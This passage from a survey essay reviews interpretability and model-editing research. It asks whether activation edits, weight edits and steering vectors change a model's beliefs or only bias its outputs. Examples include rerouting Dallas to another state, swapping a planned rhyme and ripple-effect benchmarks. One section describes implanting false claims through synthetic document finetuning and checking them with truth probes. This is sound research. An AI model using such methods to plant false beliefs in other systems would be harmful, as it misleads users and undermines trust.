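*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, using descriptions of beakers of colored liquid. The models were BART and T5, which each have an encoder that turns the input into activations and a decoder that attends to those activations as it writes. Tokens in an encoder can attend to later ones, so if a text lists what each beaker holds and then says that someone drains the second, the activations at "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect that the beaker is now empty.

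Probes could often read a beaker's final contents from the activations at its own description, but from another beaker's description they did little better than guessing the most common contents. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations at the descriptions. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with someone draining beaker 1 and the other with someone draining beaker 2. They then replaced the first text's activations at the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. Neither text describes both beakers as empty, but a model that uses the combined activations correctly should treat both as empty, so its next instruction should not drain, pour or mix either one.

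The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that fit each condition, for BART and then T5.

| Activations given to the decoder | Fits beaker 1 being empty | Fits beaker 2 being empty | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| Combined | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

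Some of the shortfall is ordinary error, because the models sometimes used a drained beaker even without an edit. If errors about the two beakers were independent, BART would satisfy both conditions about 84% of the time when it treated both beakers as empty, and T5 about 81%. T5 came fairly close to its figure, but BART didn't.

The edit was also incomplete, because it replaced only the activations for one beaker's description. The decoder could still attend to the rest, including those for the other beakers' descriptions and the final sentence, which all came from a text in which beaker 2 was full. The replacement also did some damage, since both models became more likely to use beaker 1.

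An edit that only made the model less likely to mention beaker 2 would score just as well, because no acceptable instruction uses that beaker. A stricter test would refill beaker 2 in the text and check whether the model starts using it again.

Most later language models have no separate encoder, so their activations at a beaker's description at the start of the prompt can't encode its final contents. As Tang and colleagues found with boxes, such models seem to gather much of the information about contents only when asked for it.

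### An olive made of metal

Li and colleagues copied activations from a second text. With REMEDI, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, instead learned to compute an edit from a written description. To make a model treat John as an oboist, they take h_entity, the activation at John's name, and h_attr, the model's average activation over the words "plays the oboe". The new activation at the name is

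z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every edit of a given kind. Hernandez and colleagues learned them from 5,000 examples by minimizing

L = L_target + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

The first term is −log p(target), where the target is a continuation that the new attribute should make likely, such as "the concert hall" after "John went to work at". The second term is log p(old answer), so minimizing it makes the old answer less likely. The third term penalizes any difference between the model's predictions with and without the edit at the tokens between the name and the answer. Without this penalty, the edit could succeed by making the model write "the concert hall" everywhere.

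In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the edit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.2% of cases on a benchmark of false facts, such as an athlete playing the wrong sport. Stating the new fact in the prompt did so in 80.2% of cases. GPT-J often ignored information in its prompt.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether adding a feature to a common noun also changed related features, using a dataset of the features people associate with each noun. If an olive is made of metal, for example, it should probably be shiny and inedible. The edit raised the probability of features associated with the new one by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. Unrelated features rose by 0.2 points. The noun's original features changed by only 0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation was 3.6, so some rose and others fell. Some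 of those that fell probably conflicted with the new feature.

These related changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the edit was trained to produce them. Each training example added one feature to a noun and rewarded the edit for raising the probability of a word from a second feature that often goes with the first. The tests used new pairs, so the edit had learned something general. But it may have learned to promote associated words directly, without the model inferring what follows from being made of metal.

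Some of the generated text also looks more like association than inference. When an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice. When an edit changed the origin of Wiener schnitzel to Japan, GPT-J described an anime series. The edit vectors for facts and nouns were often several times longer than the activations they changed, so the edited activations may be unlike anything the model normally computes.

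Later researchers looked for representations that a model already uses partway through a calculation, so they did not have to train an edit to produce chosen consequences. They also added comparisons with random and deliberately wrong edits.

### Moving Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers used the features to form a hypothesis about how the model reaches an answer, then tested it by changing those features in the original model.

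When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". The features suggest that it first identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital, although there is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their original activation and turned on features for another place. They had found those features with a similar prompt, such as one about the state containing Oakland. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results:

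| Place substituted for Texas | Strength of the added features | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The places that aren't US states needed stronger edits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those places fit less naturally into a calculation set up for states.

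Suppressing the Dallas features without adding anything already gave Sacramento a probability of 33% and Albany 34%, so the Sacramento result is less impressive than it looks. The Constantinople result is much harder to explain as a default answer.

Still, each edit was tested with only one question. The California features might raise the probability of "Sacramento" directly, much as some of the Texas features' effect on "Austin" is direct. Asking for the state's governor or largest city with the same edit in place would help check for this, because "Sacramento" is the wrong answer to both.

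It is also unclear what the model would believe if the edit worked as intended. The model might believe Dallas is in California, or it might only be using California as the state whose capital it has to find. A researcher could distinguish these by asking the model which state Dallas is in and whether someone driving from Dallas to Houston would cross a state line.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to varying the operation. Haiku completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for size with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the sentence's language. A fixed push toward one English word couldn't produce the right answer in all three languages. In a separate edit, they left "small" alone and replaced the features for opposites with features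 for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym in each language. That edit needed features at six times their normal activation.

They also found features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These features are active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently because it adds the volume number to a year ending in 9. When they replaced these features with ones for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the new sum (9 + 9 = 18), even though the citation doesn't mention addition.

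Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because they were informative, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a more general claim, that models keep a small set of concepts in a form that many later computations can use. It finds a vector for each token in the vocabulary by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in an activation affects what the model may write now or later. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the activation's components along the two concepts' vectors and leave the rest unchanged. When the researchers suppressed these representations, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. If the general claim is right, one swap should change the answers to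 many different questions, which the Dallas example does not establish.

### Replacing a planned rhyme

A plan also affects later computation, though it isn't a belief about the world. A writer who means to end a line with "rabbit" has to choose words that lead there. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

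They then suppressed both words at the line break and added features for "green", using 15 times the maximum normal activation for both the suppression and the addition. When the second line was fixed as far as "starving", the three most likely completions all ended in "green", with a combined probability of 41%. When the model rewrote the whole line, 73% of 500 samples ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The higher rate suggests that the edit also changed the earlier words to lead up to the new ending.

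Some of the effect still looks like a bias toward the word or the topic. Two of the lines that missed the target still mentioned green. One included "orange-green sheen", and the other contained a question about whether something was green or red. Across 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word, "green" or "rabbit", in 70% of cases. One of the successes printed by Lindsey and colleagues ends in "hare", so the edit may sometimes have supplied a meaning instead of an exact word. The new endings often don't rhyme, because the edit forced a word that the first line gave no reason to choose.

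When they changed the planned sound instead, the model was better at choosing endings that fit both the new sound and the rest of the line. With "ee" as the new sound, the most likely endings after "starving" included "chimpanzee", "flea" and "monkey".

Lindsey and colleagues found that the same edit had no effect at the other tokens they tried, so the line break seems to matter a great deal in this poem. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always make one.

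Attempts to reproduce the result in smaller models have been mixed. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, edited rhyme features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, editing at the last token before the rhyme raised the probability of "around" to 46%, while editing anywhere else left it near zero. An edit so close to the output is poor evidence of a plan, since the model has no words left to generate before the rhyme. Jacopin later confirmed that edits at the line break don't change the rhyme in these models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 8,640 generated lines. An edit at the line break could determine the next token, but its effect faded before the end of the line.

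Size probably explains some of the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if an internal representation causes a later word and shapes the words before it to fit. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in *What's the plan?* (2026), edits at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly as large.

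### Changing what a program computes

Programs are useful here because researchers can run them. If an edit changes "add the digits" to "multiply the digits", researchers can run the new program on a few test inputs to check whether it multiplies them, however the model wrote it.

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, gave models prompts that described a function, named a programming language and always ended with the same instructions. After a model had processed the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the words describing the task. The best coding models often still wrote a correct program, so the stored keys and values at the closing instructions must have carried the task.

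They edited those keys and values. To change a request for a digit sum in Rust into one for a digit product, they found the difference between the stored values for the two functions in each of the other languages, averaged these differences, and added the result:

Z ← Z + average over other languages of (Z for product − Z for sum)

Here Z stands for all the stored keys and values at the closing instructions. None of the examples used to create the edit contains Rust, so the edit can't supply a memorized Rust program. The researchers make the edit once, before the model starts writing, and every later token can attend to the edited entries.

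A program counted as a success if it passed six tests and was in the right language. In three transformer-based models and one recurrent network, edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the same language. Separate edits for the function and the language also worked together. Adding a third edit, for whether the program used a loop or called itself, made success much less likely.

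In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed a model an example program in one language and saved the model's state at the closing instructions. They put this state into a prompt without the example and only then named the language to use, so, as with forked futures, the state couldn't contain a prepared answer. Depending on the model, 93 to 100% of the new programs were correct. With random edits, none were. These rates cover only cases where the model had already succeeded without access to the original example.

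The paper's most direct measure of belief comes from a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, not from the coding models. Each sequence follows one of three statistical rules for producing symbols, which play the part of functions. One rule rarely repeats a symbol, for example. Eight sets of tokens play the part of programming languages. Since the researchers know the rules, they can calculate how likely each short continuation v is under each function f. They then choose weights b_f, adding up to 1, that bring

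Σ_f b_f p_f(v)

as close as possible to the model's own probabilities. The weight on the target function is the belief score. It is 1 if the model is certain of the target, about 0.33 if it has no idea which function applies, and 0 if it is certain of a different one.

| Task for the edit | Edit from other languages | No edit | Random direction | Wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one function with another | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
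| Supply a function the prompt left open | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Supply both function and language | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.34 | not tested |

The second row helps rule out a general disturbance as the explanation. A random edit leaves the model uncertain, while an edit toward the wrong function makes it confident in that function, so the effect depends on what the edit represents. The score also reflects the model's probabilities over several continuations, so raising the probability of one answer wouldn't be enough.

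This model could attend to only eight positions at a time, so it had to carry information forward. Another model, with full attention, predicted the sequences about equally well, but it scored 0.33 in every condition because it stored almost no information at the edited positions.

Blocking access to the task description makes the coding results easier to obtain because it removes the text that would contradict the edit. In the quaternion experiment, the model could still access the written sign. When Christensen and colleagues let another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, access the description, the edit was too weak to override it. Blocking access made the edit more successful but greatly reduced the model's ability to write working code. The edits also worked less often when the description's wording differed from the examples used to build them.

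### Comparing the consequences

The experiments vary widely in what they asked of a single kind of edit.

| Edit | Consequences checked | A useful further check |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a beaker | The next instruction avoids it and the other empty beaker | Refill it |
| Adding a feature to a noun | Probabilities of several related features | Consequences unlike those in the training examples |
| Replacing Texas | The capital | Other facts about the state, and where Dallas is |
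| Replacing "small" with "hot" | The opposite in three languages | Other questions about temperature |
| Replacing a planned rhyme | The last word and the words leading to it | Whether later lines rhyme with the new ending |
| Changing a program's function | Six test inputs, with the language preserved | Keep the original description visible |

A program that multiplies digits correctly will probably pass all six tests because they run the same few lines of code. The tests are good evidence that the program is right, but they don't amount to six separate tests of the edited state. The three languages in the "hot" experiment provide more independent tests because the model has to produce each answer in a separate run. Christensen and colleagues get similar independence by naming the language only after saving the state, since the model then has to write a different program from the same state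 each time.

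## Editing stored facts and testing what follows from them

Most of the edits in this section change a model's weights, so they last from one conversation to the next. They belong in the comparison because researchers have tested their consequences more widely than those of any other kind of edit. The usual purpose is to update a model without retraining it. If a country elects a new prime minister, for example, the edited model should give the new name and also correctly state which party leads the government, but it is harder to say how far such consequences extend.

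### Which other beliefs should change

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that a new fact often doesn't determine which other beliefs should change. One of their examples is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The claim doesn't specify which country they share, so there are at least two reasonable ways to revise other beliefs.

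| Question | If both are American | If both are Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| What is Obama's nationality? | American | Canadian |
| What is Trudeau's nationality? | American | Canadian |
| Whose career becomes hard to explain? | Trudeau's, as prime minister of Canada | Obama's, as US president |

A test that accepts only one answer to the first question would mark a reasonable model wrong. But the new fact still rules out some combinations, such as Obama being only American and Trudeau only Canadian, so a researcher can score the two answers as a pair. The researcher then has to ask both questions in the same conversation. Separate runs work well for the key in the box, but here a model could reasonably choose America in one run and Canada in the next.

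Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one. Hase and colleagues reply that it is often unclear which world is most similar. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, many other addresses would be equally plausible. An edit that puts the Space Needle in London also comes without a source or explanation, so it leaves open whether someone moved the tower or Seattle never had it. For other edits, the direction of the change is clear but its size isn't. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much.

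### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

To get definite answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and made some facts depend on others. For instance, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small transformer on them.

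They compared the transformer with a Bayesian model, which starts with equal odds and updates them by counting sentences. Suppose there are K schools where Arthur Green could have studied, and N sentences about Green's education, n of which name school u. The Bayesian model gives that school the probability

p(u) = (1 + n) / (K + N)

It then works out the probability of an occupation o by averaging over the schools:

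p(o) = Σᵤ p(o | u) p(u)

Here p(o | u) is how common the occupation is among people who studied at u.

To see how an edit should affect related beliefs, suppose there are only two schools, and all eight sentences about Green name the school of architecture. The probability that Green studied there is 90%. If half of its students become architects, compared with 5% at the other school, the probability that Green is an architect is about 46%. If the edit counts as 1,000 new sentences naming the other school, the probability that Green studied at that school rises to 99%, and the probability that Green is an architect falls to about 5%.

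Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a small update to its MLP weights. In cases where the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model always gave the edited fact correctly, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But its agreement with the Bayesian model on the dependent question fell from 97% to 1%, probably because the model kept its old answer after the correct answer had changed, not because the edit destroyed any knowledge.

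The comparison has a weakness, because the Bayesian model predicts Green's occupation only from Green's school. That is correct in this world, since Hase and colleagues generated the occupation sentences from the schools' frequencies. In the real world, someone who had often read that Green was an architect could reasonably go on believing it after learning about a different school. The transformer may also have memorized both facts without learning that one predicts the other, in which case the edit had no inference to trigger. The transformer's inconsistency on the logical tests is also little evidence about the edit, because it gave inconsistent probabilities to sentences and their negations even before the edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

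### Six tests of ripple effects

Some relations between facts are strict enough to test in ordinary models. For example, if Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses such relations to build RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with questions about facts one or two steps away. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

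| Test | Question after the edit | What the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Include Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Include Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
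| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

An edit that did nothing would pass the last two tests, so they are only useful alongside the others. Even in this example, the edit leaves some consequences open, such as who Carminowe's mother is, because Carminowe could be a half-sibling.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best scores.

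Newer methods have improved some of these scores much more than others. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known entities, making one edit at a time. SUIT is their own method.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
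| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

AlphaEdit passed every alias and preservation test, so its edits aren't tied to one exact wording. But it passed only 21% of the logical generalization tests, and it failed every test that reaches the edited entity through another entity, as the question about the record label does.

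The way these methods work may explain the pattern. They treat an MLP weight matrix W as a lookup table. The input is a vector k, which the model computes at the last token of an entity's name, and the output is a vector v, which carries information about that entity. The methods search for a new output v* that makes the desired answer likely, then compute a weight change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

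AlphaEdit also limits the weight change Δ so that it has little effect on unrelated facts, and SUIT restricts the vectors to directions that matter for the edit. The search for the value vector v* rewards only the new answer, not the facts that should follow from it.

The edit also takes effect mainly where the model processes the entity's name. A question about Prince's siblings contains the name, but one about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't. The model has to work out that the founder is Prince, and it may do so only after the edited layers. This would explain why all three methods scored zero on the second compositional test but did better on the first. The questions may also be too hard even for an unedited model, which a researcher could check by asking one about the real siblings of a company's founder.

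### Changing the route to an answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tried to make models use edited facts in later steps of reasoning. One of their examples asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, which is Portugal. If an edit changes Santos's stored citizenship, the model's answer should change too.

MCircKE, a new fact-editing method, first looks for the connections inside a model that matter most for questions that combine several facts. For example, it compares how the model processes the question about Santos with how it processes the same question about Lionel Messi. In one example examined closely, the full question used parts of the middle and late layers that a question about only one of its facts left inactive. Many fact-editing methods change earlier layers and leave these parts alone. MCircKE selects the most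 important connections (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and trains small updates only in the attention and MLP components they join.

The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 Large on a benchmark of 3,000 edits. CaKE is an earlier method that trains the model on extra multi-step examples.

| Method | Direct questions about edited facts | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 44.1% | 8.5% |
| CaKE | 71.7% | 35.0% |
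| MCircKE | 64.9% | 50.4% |

MCircKE's advantage shrank to 3 percentage points on GPT-J, where it scored 59.3% on multi-step questions and CaKE scored 56.3%. Both models are small and old, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to current ones.

The 50.4% result is also weaker evidence of a changed belief than it appears. The method selects connections using a question built from the same chain of facts as the test, although with the original answer. It could therefore improve accuracy on the consequences the researchers had in mind without improving it on others. On questions with exactly two steps, accuracy was 67.9%, slightly higher than on direct questions about the edited facts. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be worth checking how often the model gets a consequence right but the edited fact wrong, because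 in those cases it can't be inferring the consequence from the fact.

### How deeply a model holds a new fact

Slocum and colleagues compared implanted claims with what a model learns in ordinary training, and they call the degree of resemblance belief depth. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it still asserts the claim under scrutiny (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim in the same way as what it had already learned.

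They chose 24 false claims. Nine were egregious, such as honeybees breaking the sound barrier, and five were subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The other ten were about recent events, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after.

Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. This partly solves the problem that Hase and colleagues raised. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it. The description can include which of these happens, so it is clearer what the edited model should answer.

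Slocum and colleagues then tried three ways of implanting each claim in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts. The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on text written as though the claim were true. For this, they had a language model write 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

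To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models practical tasks, asked about direct consequences, and asked for Fermi estimates, rough calculations from guessed quantities. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one task was to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Baking temperature affects how long ovens last, so the claim should affect the estimate even though the question doesn't mention it. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous responses.

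Prompting and synthetic documents both made the models use most of the claims in all three kinds of test, although the egregious claims generalized less well. AlphaEdit largely failed, often implanting one part of a claim without the rest.

The judge may have given some credit for just mentioning a claim. One invented claim was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked each model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. The answer from the model trained on documents included the invented research as a reason for demand and gave an estimate of $66 million. The prompted model's answer also included the claim, but its estimate was $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the claim. One response from each model can't show a reliable difference,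 but these responses show that an answer can include a claim that has little effect on the estimate.

Training on synthetic documents also makes a model more likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency by adding the web pages and by starting each document with a tag that the model didn't learn to predict. Some of it remained, so the generality scores for this method may be slightly too high.

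With the number of documents fixed, 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked directly about the claim, but much less well when they tested practical tasks, consequences and estimates. Direct questions alone would have missed most of the benefit of varied documents.

### When the model meets resistance

Prompted models tended to give up the false claims when challenged, while models trained on documents kept most of them. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. When told to answer with what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected the amendment, but the model trained on documents repeated the false result.

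Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the claims and encouraged it to look for contradictions in up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most about 10% of cases.

Outside evidence had a larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on documents often abandoned the false claim. This doesn't show that the implanted beliefs were unusually shallow, because an unedited model also often abandoned the truth when the search returned the false account. Search results seem to override much of what this model has learned.

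### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. Whether prompting or training on documents had implanted the false claim, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false. The egregious claims were the main exception. The probe therefore usually classified prompted claims as true even though the model would drop them when challenged.

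They then used a stricter method, which they call adversarial probing. They trained one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents for 20 false claims and 20 true ones. The test also included 20 facts on which they had done no extra training. Without the true claims, a probe could succeed just by recognizing which claims came from synthetic documents. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

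The probes identified most of the false claims. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before. The probes found no general direction in the activations that separated these claims from facts the model had learned normally.

The claims that the probes did identify may still be beliefs. Synthetic documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and one probe relied partly on features for what is normal or conventional. That probe may have detected the documents' style instead of the model's disbelief.

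### Consistency without robustness

The prompting results show that a model can draw the right consequences from a claim and still give it up easily. For instance, the prompted model built the invented Fibonacci effect into a plan for trading software and cited it when recommending what finance students should study. Prompting did almost as well as training on synthetic documents when the researchers tested consequences, and clearly worse only when they challenged the claim.

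A model that gives up a claim may still have believed it before, as with the key in the box. The prompted model has only a few paragraphs supporting the claim, and its weights still contain whatever it learned about the truth.

However, prompting also looks a lot like pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it kept up the pretense well on direct questions but much less well when they asked it to examine its own reasoning. In training, labeling each synthetic document as false weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little effect on the others. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend, it stopped endorsing the claims once they removed those instructions.

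*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompted claims behave more like learned ones by training a model on 200 to 500 synthetic documents per fact. Each document follows a system prompt that states the fact. The training is meant to teach the model to treat anything in the system prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to repeated challenges.

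An activation edit also leaves the original fact in the weights, so it could easily have the same weakness. If an edit made a model place Paris in Italy, the model might recommend Italian phrasebooks but still place Paris in France when asked to check its answer. A researcher would need to test both the recommendations and the response to being asked to check, with the edit in place each time.

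## Whether steering vectors set a state or only bias the answer

If an edit makes a model place Paris in Italy, a researcher can list at least some of the consequences. Most steering vectors target broader traits, which have no transition rule, so the evidence is less direct. Researchers have compared steering with the activations a model produces naturally and checked whether steering's effect combines with new information the way a change of belief would.

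### How to build a function vector

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", a model will usually complete "house →" with "casa". A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform such a task without useful examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built these vectors from the outputs of attention heads, because attention brings information from the examples to the last token.

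For translation into Spanish, the construction has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The prompt keeps the same words, but its examples no longer show translation.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
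4. Choose the heads that raise it most and add up their average outputs.

The sum is the function vector. To steer the model, the researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

Todd and colleagues built the vector from ten attention heads in GPT-J. Adding it raised average accuracy across six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples.

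A bias toward particular words can't explain how one vector makes a model translate English words into Spanish, because the same vector has to produce "casa" for "house" and "perro" for "dog". The vector also has little effect when added in late layers, so it seems to depend on computation in the layers that follow.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) checked more directly whether such vectors point toward answers. Nadaf used a simpler kind of function vector, the average activation with 15 correct examples minus the average with none, for 12 tasks in six models, and converted each vector into scores for output tokens as if it were the model's final activation. Even when steering was over 90% accurate, almost none of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The result barely changed when Nadaf corrected for differences between layers, a check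 needed because a vector that works in an early layer needn't resemble a final activation.

Nadaf also reports that steering often succeeds where the answer can't be read from the model's activations. In one Llama model, steering made the model name the right capital city 88% of the time, while the best reading of the unsteered activations put the answer among its top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the reading counted only if it identified the answer's first token immediately.

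### Comparing steering with the model's own activations

Function vectors evidently change later computation. Shih and colleagues asked whether they do this by recreating the activation that correct examples would have produced. If so, copying that activation from a run with correct examples should also work, as should a vector no larger than the change those examples make.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on putting verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish, with 64 new prompts for each. Every test starts from a shuffled prompt and edits only the last token. For each query, they compared the right answer with a wrong one from the same task, such as "casa" and "perro" for "house":

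margin = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

As a reference, they replaced the activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the one from the matching correct prompt. The model then preferred the right answer on every prompt. The normalized effect of any other edit is

E = (average gain in margin from the edit) / (average gain from the reference)

An edit that does nothing scores 0, and one that works as well as the reference scores 1.

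| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's own natural change, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
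| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The last four edits in the table are as long as the full-strength vector.

Both predictions failed. Copying the model's own activation at one layer had almost no effect, and a function vector of natural size had almost none either. Successful steering therefore doesn't need to recreate the natural activation at the layer where it acts.

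The choice of layer limits what we can conclude from this. The heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues made their edits at layers 7 and 8, before those heads bring their information to the last token. The copied activation may therefore contain little about the task. The model could still form a task state a few layers later, and the function vector might supply early what those heads normally add.

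Copying the activation at a later layer from a donor prompt into the current prompt would test whether steering sets a state or only biases the answer. Nadaf found that, on tasks where steering works well, copying activations at certain layers fully recovered the right answer. But an activation from a late enough layer already contains the donor's answer, so the two prompts should contain different queries. In an English-to-Spanish task, if the donor asks for "dog" and the current prompt asks for "house", copying a task state should produce "casa", while copying an answer would produce "perro".

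A simple explanation for the failure at natural size is that the gain in margin is proportional to the vector's length. If so, shrinking the Qwen vector by a factor of 77 should reduce its effect from 0.544 to about 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 0.03, which is within the margin of error of the measured 0.017. The natural-size test therefore adds little to the finding that the effective vectors are very large, and it shows no sign of a threshold at which the model switches to a new state.

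### What the controls rule out

The equal-size controls test whether any disturbance that large would help. In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly helped, so its direction matters. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the correct one, although a random direction helped much less.

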